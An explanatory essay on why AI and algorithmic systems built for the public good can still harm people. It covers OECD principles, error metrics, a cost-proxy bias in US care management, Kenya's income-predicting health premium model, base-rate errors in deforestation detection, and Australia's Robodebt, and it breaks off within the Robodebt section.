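# Why AI built for the public good can still cause harm, and how to monitor for it

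## What is responsible AI, and why is a good purpose not enough?

Responsible artificial intelligence (responsible AI, or RAI) is AI that people design, use and govern so that it respects rights, is fair, safe and transparent, has someone accountable for it, and serves the public good. Governments, hospitals, charities and companies build some AI with the stated purpose of serving the public good, such as systems to find eye disease early, help farmers use less water or turn text into sign language. Such public-good AI meets that part of the definition by design, but its purpose alone does not ensure that it meets the others.

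The first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. It revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The Recommendation does not bind them in law, though adherents make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and it has five principles:

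1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone involved should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as lower inequality and a protected environment.
2. Respect for human rights, democracy and the law. Fairness and privacy belong here. Organisations should also put safeguards in place against misuse, including unintentional misuse.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects badly should have enough information to challenge its output.
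4. Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire it if it risks undue harm.
5. Accountability. Those who build and run a system answer for it according to their role, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks in every phase of its life.

Only the first of the OECD's five principles is about purpose. The OECD describes the five as complementary and asks adherents to consider them as a whole, so a good purpose does not make up for falling short on the other four. The duties also continue after launch, since the OECD's definition of a system's life cycle includes an "operate and monitor" phase. The decision to retire a system can come at any point in that phase.

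### Who is involved, and what can happen to them

The OECD calls those who play an active part in a system's life "AI actors", including the organisations that deploy or operate it. Its wider term, "stakeholders", covers everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. For monitoring, it helps to split these groups further into developers, deployers, users and affected people.

*Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024) describes a system that illustrates the roles. In the Mexican state of Jalisco, about 500,000 people with diabetes need a yearly check for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can lead to blindness, and the state has roughly fifty retina specialists. A state government team built software that grades photographs of the retina and helps decide whom to refer. That team is the developer. A clinic or health service that puts the software into service is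 a deployer, and one government can be both. The clinicians who read the output are users. The affected people are mainly the patients, who may never use the software themselves, including any who wait longer because the software prioritized others.

A risk is a harm that may happen, and people judge it by its likelihood and severity. A harm is damage that somebody has suffered, such as sight lost because the software missed an eye disease. The OECD lists kinds of risk (harmful bias, threats to safety and privacy, effects on labour rights) but defines neither word. An expert can find evidence of risks by reading a design document and questioning the team, but finding evidence of harms requires checking what happened to the people the system was used on.

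### How to count a system's errors

Many AI systems built for the public good sort cases into those to flag and those to leave alone. In a hypothetical example, a screening tool examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
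| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person the tool wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). The tool is right about 935 people in 1,000, but that total doesn't show that 20 sick people go home untreated. The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false positive gives a healthy person a worrying wait and takes up a specialist's appointment, while a false negative can deprive a sick person of the chance of early treatment.

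All three measures depend on ground truth, the verified outcome against which the tool's output is checked. A clinic that examines only the patients the tool flags can calculate the tool's precision but not its sensitivity, because the clinic never learns about the cases the tool missed.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others, and whether a monitoring team notices depends on the measure it picks. The Jalisco team reported two early fairness results to its mentors. The first was disparate impact, the ratio between the rates at which two groups get a given result. It ranged from 0.93 to 1.07, which the team called excellent against the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The second was equal opportunity difference, usually defined as the gap in sensitivity between two groups, and it ranged from 0.001 to 0.149. At the top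 of that range, if 100 people in each group had the disease, the software would find about 15 fewer of them in one group than in the other. So the software can refer two groups at nearly the same rate and still miss many more sick people in one of them.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim examined here, that a good purpose does not prevent harm, comes from Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, a mentoring project of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The project pairs teams building AI with expert mentors. Scaling means taking a system to more users, new places or new purposes. CEIMIA, GPAI's centre of expertise in Montreal, coordinates the project. GPAI began as a separate international initiative and is now part of an integrated partnership with the OECD. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the partnership includes 44 countries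 and more than 240 experts.

The first round took place in 2023. As Le Peuch (2024) recounts in *2023 GPAI Summit*, GPAI's working group on responsible AI invited applications from teams with a responsible-AI focus that were struggling to scale, and five teams completed the programme. Each picked out its most serious obstacle, explored with the mentors how to apply RAI principles at a larger scale, and wrote an implementation plan. The five were:

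- COMPREHENSIV, which worked on health screening;
- a team from Jalisco with a system for forests, separate from the later retinopathy project;
- ergoCub, a robotics project concerned with the safety of physical work, which received an award at GPAI's summit in New Delhi;
- Wysdom, which worked on chatbots;
- Particip.ai, whose field was public participation.

Early disease detection, COMPREHENSIV's field, shows why the mentors looked beyond purpose. Hardly anyone objects to finding disease early, but even a well-intentioned screening programme produces both kinds of error in the table above. Somebody has to decide how many of each are acceptable and what happens to people who are flagged.

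GPAI's report on this first round, published in December 2023, warned that RAI risks can arise even when a project has a clear social or environmental good, and recommended that teams treat responsibility as more than good intentions. It also recommended that each project track its own RAI indicators, which are defined measurements of whether the system meets a given requirement, such as equal error rates across groups. Projects should also set dedicated RAI KPIs (key performance indicators), consult stakeholders, and share the results with them. An RAI KPI here means an indicator with a target, a deadline and an owner. Letting each project choose its own indicators is useful because a forest system and a chatbot fail in different ways, but it also means a team can choose the measures on which it does well. Consulting stakeholders and sharing results give outsiders a chance to object.

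The second round, in 2024, was larger. According to Howson, the consultant who prepared GPAI's report on it, 42 teams applied and 21 took part, eight in a global track and 13 in an African track that Canada's International Development Research Centre supported. Applicants needed an AI application that had at least reached the pilot stage. A committee of mentors and project leaders then considered how far each application was based on RAI principles and what its team wanted to scale, and sought a balance of topics, regions, gender, and public and private bodies. Each team had a lead mentor, supporting mentors and six formal sessions between June and November. Each team finished with a written account of its challenges and a plan with steps, a timeline and measures of progress.

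Howson concludes from the two rounds that a social or environmental aim is not enough, and neither is applying RAI principles only at the design stage. "Nor is it enough to ensure technical excellence," Howson adds, because a team has to keep the project responsible as it grows. Several of the 2024 cases support this. For example, researchers in New Delhi had built PredictGAD, which reads eye scans for a structural defect that raises the risk of glaucoma. The mentors were satisfied with its data and accuracy, but they were unsure who would follow up flagged patients, who would control patients' data, and how the tool would reach poor districts when the scanner it needs is expensive and hard to move.

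Migam, a Polish company building a sign-language avatar, had sound rules for its users' data, but charities supplied much of its best training footage, often without proper agreements with the people who appeared in it. Migam planned to reduce each video to a moving skeleton of joints and lines before training, and then dispose of the raw recordings. Howson found that most teams had likewise thought carefully about users' privacy but less about the people whose data had made the system possible. One of the 20 recommendations in Howson's report is to continuously monitor whether a project adheres to responsible AI as it scales.

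### What kind of evidence this is

Both rounds rest on expert judgement about a few projects. The teams volunteered, and the organisers chose among them. The mentors recorded risks and gaps in planning, but nobody measured harm to patients, workers or farmers, or followed a comparison group of similar teams without mentors. A committee of GPAI experts was to check the 2024 teams' progress after the mentoring had ended and the report was out, so the report contains plans and few results. It also comes from the project whose work it describes, and GPAI and OECD members did not review it for approval.

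Twenty-six teams that volunteered for help cannot show how common such gaps are among public-good systems in general. But the selection arguably strengthens the case that good intentions leave gaps, since the organisers favoured teams that already took responsibility seriously and the mentors still found important things missing. Later documents do not establish whether the mentoring prevented any harm. CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités* (2025) reports that 40 African mentors went through its training, which had four modules and ten hours of teaching in all, and that about 20 of them now lead the initiative. The African Centre for Technology Studies has since offered the same kind of support to winners of its funding competition, the *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge*. This suggests that the programme has spread, but evidence of its effect would have to come from the people the mentored systems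 reach.

### Where harm can enter

The 2024 cases suggest four places to look for harm. One is the choice of what a system predicts. Researchers at Orange Innovation Poland wanted virtual agents to recognise whether a customer was satisfied and adapt in real time. Their mentors asked what the company would use this for, because a system that reads people's moods to inform them can also manipulate them into buying.

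Another is how often the system errs, and on whom the errors fall, as with the gap in sensitivity in Jalisco.

Whether a system causes harm can also depend on where it is used and who uses it. Greenlive Agriculture, a group of engineering students in Cameroon, set out to reduce the water that tomato growers need but could not find suitable local data. Crops in Australia or Morocco have different requirements, so a model trained on data from those countries could give a Cameroonian farmer bad advice even if its code had no faults.

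The remaining place is the organisation around the system, including whether it takes complaints, acts on warnings and gives staff time to check. Websensa, a Polish firm whose assistant answers questions from a company's internal documents, began its mentoring with a technical problem, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. It ended by writing guidelines for its clients because it had concluded that technical safeguards are "only effective if a risk-aware implementation team diligently applies them".

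## How can a system that works as designed harm the people it is meant to help?

A system that works as designed can still cause harm because of what it was designed to predict, or because its statistical method tends to err in the same direction for the same group. In an American programme for seriously ill patients, software predicted spending when the hospitals needed to know how ill patients were. In Kenya's public health insurance, a model predicts something close to household income, which is what the government wants to know, but its predictions tend to be too high for the poorest households.

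### When spending stands in for illness

Every prediction model has a target variable, the quantity its developers train it to predict. Organisations often have no direct record of what they care about, such as medical need, so the developers pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as medical spending.

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to identify candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, which by industry estimates covered about 200 million people a year in total at the time. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, together with the patients' later health records.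 Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with equal scores would be equally sick on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 White patients had. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

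The gap arose because the algorithm was designed to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research for the likely reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Accurate cost forecasts therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. A monitoring team that checked the forecasts against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

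To see how this affected the list of candidates, the researchers simulated a fairer one. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual health that year, which no model has in advance. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

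| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of the three on ordinary measures of performance, yet the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Doctors' judgement reduced the difference only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept its enrolment rate at each level of the score but chosen patients at random within each level, the share would have been 18.3%. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

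The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version of the product. The patient data are now more than ten years old, so the study is evidence of how a target can mislead, but weak evidence of how American hospitals choose patients today.

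Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad target sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the cost example and reports that a method called AEquity could pick out the least biased of the same three targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital could run such a check before paying for a full model, if its records contain a better target.

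### How Kenya predicts income

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) took over public health insurance in October 2024 as part of the government's push for universal coverage. Under the previous fund, informal workers, who have no payslip, could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Now everyone must register, and contributions rise with income. The Health Ministry says the system pools contributions from households, employers and government, with cross-subsidy and state support for vulnerable households, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

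Africa Check's guide to the new system, *Kenya* (2026), confirms the current rates. Employers deduct 2.75% of gross pay, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month. SHA charges households without a salary 2.75% of their estimated income, based on a questionnaire, with the same minimum. Informal workers make up 83% of the workforce, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, so what most working households owe depends on this estimate. Economists call this way of estimating income a proxy means test. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America more often use it to decide who is poor enough to receive cash or food.

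Most of what the public knows about the Kenyan model comes from an investigation that two newsrooms, Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports, published with the Guardian in May 2026 after more than ten months. SHA had released a general formula but not the questions behind it, and it answered the reporters' information request only after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) and its accompanying methodology describe a model with 43 variables, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and whether the household owns a radio. SHA trained the model, a linear regression, on a 2021 national survey of 17,000 households. It gives each answer a weight and adds the weights up, with separate versions for towns and countryside. It predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, where consumption is the value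 of the goods and services a household uses. Consumption is itself a fairly close proxy for income, used because surveys tend to measure spending more reliably than earnings.

### Why such a model overestimates the poor

Two households that give the same answers get the same prediction, whatever they earn. At best, the prediction is the average for households with those answers. A family that has just lost its harvest still has its iron roof and radio, so it gets the same prediction as a family that owns the same things and had a good year.

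The size of the effect follows from how least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, works. Call a household's true income y, the prediction p and the average income m. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. As a result, the predictions also average m, and the errors (y − p) have no correlation with the predictions, since any remaining correlation would allow a better set of weights. The covariance of p and y therefore equals the variance of p. R², the share of the variance in income that the model explains, is the variance of p divided by the variance of y. The line that gives the average prediction at each true income has a slope equal to the covariance of p and y divided by the variance of y, and that is also R². If the relationship is a straight line, then:

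average prediction = m + R²(y − m)

Unless R² is 1, predictions shrink towards the mean. In an invented example, the average income is 30,000 shillings a month and R² is 0.4. Households that earn 12,000 get an average prediction of 30,000 − 0.4 × 18,000 = 22,800, and those that earn 80,000 get 30,000 + 0.4 × 50,000 = 50,000. At the official rate of 2.75%, the poorer group pays an average monthly premium of 627 shillings instead of the 330 due on its actual income, while the richer group pays 1,375 instead of 2,200.

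| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| True income | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| Average predicted income | 22,800 | 50,000 |
| Premium on true income | 330 | 2,200 |
| Premium on predicted income | 627 | 1,375 |
| Predicted premium as a share of true income | 5.2% | 1.7% |

Across all households, the overcharges and undercharges cancel out, apart from the effect of the minimum premium. The government collects about as much as it would if it knew everyone's income, but more of the money comes from the poor. An official who checked only total revenue would miss this. A team that grouped households by predicted income would miss it too, because households predicted to earn 22,800 do earn about 22,800 on average. The error appears only when households are grouped by actual income, which requires a survey.

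SHA's model predicts a logarithm, so the shrinkage applies to proportions instead of shillings. The reporters' reconstruction had an R² of 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside. The formula implies that the prediction for a rural household living on half the typical amount is about 1.5 times too high, and for one living on a quarter of it, about 2.1 times too high. In towns, the factors are about 1.3 and 1.6.

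Economists knew about this weakness well before the Kenyan launch. VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes* warned that standard proxy means tests tend to overestimate the living standards of the poorest and underestimate those of the richest, and that practitioners did not fully appreciate such flaws.

### What the audit found

SHA disclosed the variables and the form of the equation but not the weights. The reporters obtained the 2021 survey from Kenya's statistics bureau, refitted the model on 80% of the households and tested it on the other 20%. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction.

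Lighthouse Reports found that the model overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16%. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the richest. The audit also counted exclusion errors, meaning poor households that the model classes as not poor. With the cutoff set at the poorest 40% of households, roughly those below the poverty line, the model wrongly excluded 39% of them. With the cutoff at the poorest 25%, it wrongly excluded more than half.

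Poor households that resembled better-off ones in some way fared worst. The model was more likely to miss a poor household if it had electricity, its head had finished secondary school, it was in a richer county or most of its members were women. One elderly couple in the survey, farmers in Murang'a County, drank rainwater and sometimes skipped meals. Under the model, they would have owed more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the husband had a year of vocational training.

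The audit has limits. SHA may clean its data or adjust its predictions in ways it did not disclose. Applicants fill in the form themselves and may answer differently than they would to a survey interviewer. The reporters also did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums. But the algebra predicts an error in the same direction for any model of this kind, so the direction does not depend on an exact copy of SHA's weights. *Social protection in Kenya*, a working paper by Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025) on a proxy means test for Kenyan health subsidies, reported a lower exclusion error in its original abstract, 25.9% for the bottom 40%. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew the paper in May 2026, so it is weak evidence against the audit.

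The reporters also looked for people whom the premiums had hurt. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, avoided registering until she broke her leg. The system set her premium at 650 shillings a month, and she had to pay a full year's premiums, 7,800 shillings, before an operation. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home, and she had the operation a week later. She has not been able to afford aftercare. A community health worker told the reporters that people were dying at home because they could not pay. Nobody has counted such cases or worked out how many of those people could have paid a correct premium.

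Payment figures suggest a wider problem but don't show its cause. Africa Check reports that at the end of March 2026, SHA had 16.81 million principal members, 12.6 million of them informal workers, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Even if every active contributor were an informal worker, about 7.8 million informal workers would not have been contributing. Some may have found the premium too high, and others may have put off paying until they fell ill.

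### The warnings and the Authority's defence

IDinsight, a consultancy SHA had hired to evaluate the model, warned SHA before the launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey contained too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks, and that the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" contributions. Days before the launch, IDinsight delivered adjustments that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but it did not guarantee that the model would improve overall. One unnamed source told the reporters that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had also warned that the model would struggle with irregular earnings. Another blamed political pressure for the decision to go ahead.

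David Khaoya, a co-author of the withdrawn paper, was an early developer of the system, and his account suggests that officials chose which way it should err. The designers could assess more poor households correctly and let more rich ones underpay, or assess more rich households correctly and make more poor ones overpay. According to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), Khaoya said the government prioritized assessing the wealthy correctly. He reasoned that a poor person who pays too much can appeal, while a rich person who pays too little will never report it. The system's fairness therefore depends on appeals from the people with the least time and money to make them. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, appealed, and the automated line turned her down without giving a reason.

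SHA did not answer the reporters' detailed questions, but it publicly defended its means-testing model that week. It said it had assessed 45% of informal households at 300 to 500 shillings a month, another 47% at 501 to 850, and only 0.4% at more than 3,500, according to *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026). SHA called the model equitable, said it protected low-income households, and promised to refine it as more data came in.

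Those figures show that very high bills are uncommon, but not whether poor households pay too much for their income, because SHA gave no true incomes to compare with the premiums. The poorer household in the invented example pays 627 shillings when it should pay 330, and SHA would count it among the 92% who pay 850 or less.

### The case for means testing

A government with a limited budget has good reason to estimate incomes, because if it helps everyone equally, much of the money goes to people who are not poor. According to a 2017 article published by the IMF, proxy means tests at least halved the inclusion of non-poor households in most of the African cases studied, but they also left out many of the poor.

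*Targeting households and individuals* (2017), a set of slides on these methods, compares their effects in a population where 20% of people are poor. An equal payment to everyone cut the poverty rate to 17.1%, and a basic proxy means test did slightly better with the money, cutting it to 16.3%. But with a fixed poverty line, the test missed 80% of the poor on average. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) found that no method brought poverty below about three-quarters of its starting level, even with a budget that would have ended poverty if the government had known everyone's income.

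Kenya's older flat fee of 500 shillings also had a fault. Under it, the hypothetical household earning 12,000 shillings would pay 4.2% of its income, and the one earning 80,000 would pay 0.6%. Under the predicted premiums, the richer household at least pays more than twice as much as the poorer one, although both pay more than before.

Leaving the choice to local people caused problems too. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Who Is Poor?* (2025) reviewed an earlier Kenyan scheme that paid premiums for poor households. Some counties relied on local leaders to choose the households. Politicians used places to reward supporters, and only 48% of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration. The brief describes proxy means tests as objective and standardised, but notes that they may leave out some poor people. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and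 colleagues report that people involved in the earlier scheme also had doubts about SHA's test. They feared that it would exclude poor people, that applicants could manipulate it, and that it would miss communities' own understanding of poverty.

### Which remedies could work

Changing the prediction target worked in the American case because the hospital's records contained a closer measure of need. It would help less in Kenya, where consumption is already close to what the government wants to know and the problem comes from predicting averages. Developers there could change how they fit the model, for instance by using quantile regression to predict a low point in the range of incomes among similar households instead of the average. In the slides' comparison, this reduced poverty to 15.5%, the lowest rate among the methods mentioned here. If used to set premiums, it would overcharge fewer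 poor households and undercharge more rich ones, the opposite of the choice Khaoya described.

Developers could also spread the predictions back out by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R². The average prediction would then be right at every income level, but the errors for individual households would grow. With an R² of 0.4, the typical error would rise by 58%.

More data helps only if it is the right kind. In Kenya, a larger survey with the same questions would leave R² about the same, but questions that reveal more about income would raise it. At an R² of 0.7, the household that earns 12,000 would get an average prediction of 17,400 instead of 22,800. A newer survey with more poor households would also address IDinsight's criticism of the old one. When the reporters applied IDinsight's adjustments, the share of correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%. But they tested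 the changes on the 2021 survey, and the adjusted model might have performed differently on households in 2024.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding data can make a model's results worse when the model predicts the wrong target. Suppose a hospital adds patients' distance from the nearest clinic to a model that predicts costs from past costs. People who live far away use less care, so of two patients with the same past spending, the more distant one is probably sicker but will probably cost less next year. Including distance therefore improves the cost forecast but ranks the sicker patient lower. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is related in opposite directions to the proxy (here, cost) and the real goal (here, health need). Applying the rule requires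 some knowledge of the real goal, which the developers lacked when they settled for a proxy.

A fallback for low earners would limit the harm when the model is wrong. SHA could charge the 300-shilling minimum to every household with a predicted income below, say, 25,000 shillings. The household that earns 12,000 would pay 300 instead of 627 if it received the average prediction. Better-off households with low predictions would also pay the minimum, so the government would have to make up the lost revenue elsewhere. One of IDinsight's proposed rules worked in a similar way, moving every household whose head was retired or out of work into a low income band.

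The government could also stop predicting individual incomes. Brown and colleagues found that a basic income, or payments based on a simple demographic scorecard, reduced poverty as well, or almost as well, as more elaborate tests. That finding concerns cash payments, however, and Kenya would lose premium income if it made insurance free for everyone. As a middle course, it could subsidise broad groups such as people in drought-prone areas, young children, people over 70 and people with disabilities, mainly from general government revenue, which is among the practices KEMRI-Wellcome Trust recommends. Some well-off people would benefit, but the government might lose less income than the premiums it is owed, since most informal members are not paying them.

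## Why can a small error rate do great harm?

The Kenyan premium model overcharges most of the poorest households. But even when a system is right about the great majority of cases, most of the people it accuses can be innocent if the thing it looks for is rare. Agencies often want AI to search for rare things. GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, reports in *Artificial intelligence for environmental crime enforcement* (2026) that environmental enforcement bodies, for example, have to watch vast and remote areas with few staff.

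### Why most flags can be wrong

In GPAI's 2023 mentoring round, one team from the Mexican state of Jalisco had a system for detecting illegal deforestation. Such systems typically compare satellite images of the same place from different dates, using a model to find where forest has become pasture, crops or bare soil. An image can show that the trees are gone but not whether the owner had permission to fell them, so officials also have to check permits. The Jalisco system was 80% accurate in preliminary tests, but GPAI's report on the round doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity.

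To see what such a figure could mean, suppose a state has 100,000 parcels of land, owners have illegally cleared 1% of them, and a system for detecting this has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Illegally cleared | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,800 | 20,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 79,200 | 79,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 80% of the parcels, but only 800 of the 20,600 it flags are illegal, a precision of about 4%. Inspectors would have to visit about 26 flagged parcels to find one offence. This base-rate effect occurs because lawful parcels outnumber illegal ones by 99 to 1, so a modest error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than there are offences.

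Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the system found every illegal clearing, precision would rise only to 4.8%. If its specificity rose to 99% instead, it would flag 990 lawful parcels, and precision would be about 45%. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a flag is correct = odds before the flag × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Here the odds that a parcel was illegally cleared start at 1 to 99. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a flag multiplies those odds by 4, giving 4 to 99. If specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity stays the same, a flag multiplies them by 80, giving 80 to 99. The starting odds matter as much as the model. In a district where owners had illegally cleared one parcel in five, half of the original system's flags would be correct. An agency can therefore improve precision without changing the software by searching only where it has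 other reasons for suspicion.

The rule also shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge the Jalisco system. If the team had tested it on equal numbers of cleared and lawful parcels, an accuracy of 80% could mean a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 99%, or a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 61%. On the 100,000 parcels, precision would be 38% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. A program that never flagged any of those parcels would be 99% accurate but would miss every cleared one.

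Real maps have the same problem. Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, used satellite images and a deep-learning model to map crops such as coffee, cocoa and oil palm, which cover less than 1% of the continent. The map's overall accuracy was 99.6%, but it missed 34% of the area under tree crops, and 17% of the area it labelled as tree crops was something else.

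### Why a system may suit statistics but not fines

Jalisco's mentors thought the system was fit for tracking deforestation trends but perhaps not for imposing fines or prosecuting people. A fine requires the system to be right about a particular owner, whereas a trend requires only a good total, which analysts can correct if they know the error rates. Jiang and colleagues made such a correction after independently checking a sample of places. For every 100 hectares the map labelled as tree crops, 83 were tree crops, and those 83 were 66% of the true area. The true area was therefore about 126 hectares, so the researchers scaled up their estimates.

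Without such a correction, even trends can mislead. If illegal clearing in the invented state doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 3%, from 20,600 to 21,200, because nearly all flags are false alarms. But if a dry year made forests look thinner and specificity fell from 80% to 79%, the system would produce 990 extra flags without any new offences. An official who tracked the raw number of flags would overlook the doubling in illegal clearing but report the dry year as a rise in crime.

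The Jalisco team planned to have people validate the system's findings and to create a way to dispute them. Suppose that staff looked at sharper images of all 20,600 flagged parcels, correctly cleared 95% of the lawful ones and kept 95% of the illegal ones. That would leave 760 offences and 990 false accusations, a precision of 43%. This is a large improvement for a desk check, but still too low to justify fines without a site visit. The estimate also assumes that people and software make different mistakes. If both mistake a shaded orchard for forest, the second check adds little.

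### When a map takes a coffee farm for forest

Shaded farms are already a practical problem in the European Union. Its deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya, wood and some products made from them. Importers must show that the goods come from land that nobody has deforested since 31 December 2020. Large operators have to comply from December 2026 and qualifying small enterprises from June 2027, according to Solidaridad's *Mitigating False Positives in Agroforestry Supply Chains* (2026). (Solidaridad is a development organisation that works with farmers.)

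To judge whether someone has cut down a forest since 2020, an importer needs to know where the forests were that year. Many smallholders grow coffee and cocoa under taller trees. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026) notes that cocoa farms in West Africa range from full-sun plantations to plots with varying densities of shade trees. From above, a shaded plot can look like forest. If a map labels it as forest in 2020 and the farmer later prunes or replants, the change looks like deforestation.

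Jiang and colleagues checked the global forest map for 2020 from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, against their own reference samples. The first version misclassified 43% of the samples and the second 10%, compared with 4% for the researchers' own map. Between the two versions, the area that the Commission's map showed as forest but the researchers' map showed as tree crops fell by 53% in Brazil but by only 12% in Colombia. In Colombia, the second version generally recognised large oil palm plantations as farmland but often still showed small coffee plots as forest. A company with a big, uniform plantation therefore runs less risk of a false alarm than a family that keeps shade trees, although shade trees are better for wildlife.

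The researchers also took a random sample of places where their crop map overlapped with an older record of forest loss between 2000 and 2020. Of these places, 36% were real conversions of forest to crops, and 35% were replanting or other work on existing plantations, mostly those of smallholders. In these two groups, an importer who treated every recorded loss as deforestation would have been wrong about half the time.

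This is evidence of a risk, but nobody has yet counted the farmers who lost a buyer because of a map error. The researchers' own map also contains errors, and the regulation requires importers to investigate using each farm's location rather than rely on maps alone. But a trader with many suppliers may find it cheaper to drop a flagged farmer than to investigate. Solidaridad says its pilot project cut false positives to between 4% and 11% by combining sharper satellite images, machine learning and information from the field. If those figures are the share of lawful plots wrongly flagged, then in an area with 10,000 lawful plots, the farmers of 400 to 1,100 plots would still have to show that their land complies.

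### Robodebt

The harm from a false flag depends on what an organisation does with it. In Australia, the government used unreliable calculations to claim that people owed it money, and left them to prove otherwise.

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry's findings by the country's prudential regulator, APRA. Robodebt used income averaging rather than machine learning. The department spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year, then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

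Averaging works for people whose pay never changes, but it can create false debts for people whose pay varies. In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The student earns nothing while claiming, so is entitled to the full amount. Averaging turns this into an income of A$500 in every fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$175. Over 13 fortnights, the student appears to owe A$2,275 but owes nothing. An expert who analysed averaging for the inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

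People who disputed a debt had to find payslips or bank records, sometimes from years earlier. The department knew its figure was an average but treated it as correct unless the person could show otherwise. The Royal Commission wrote in its final report that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023).

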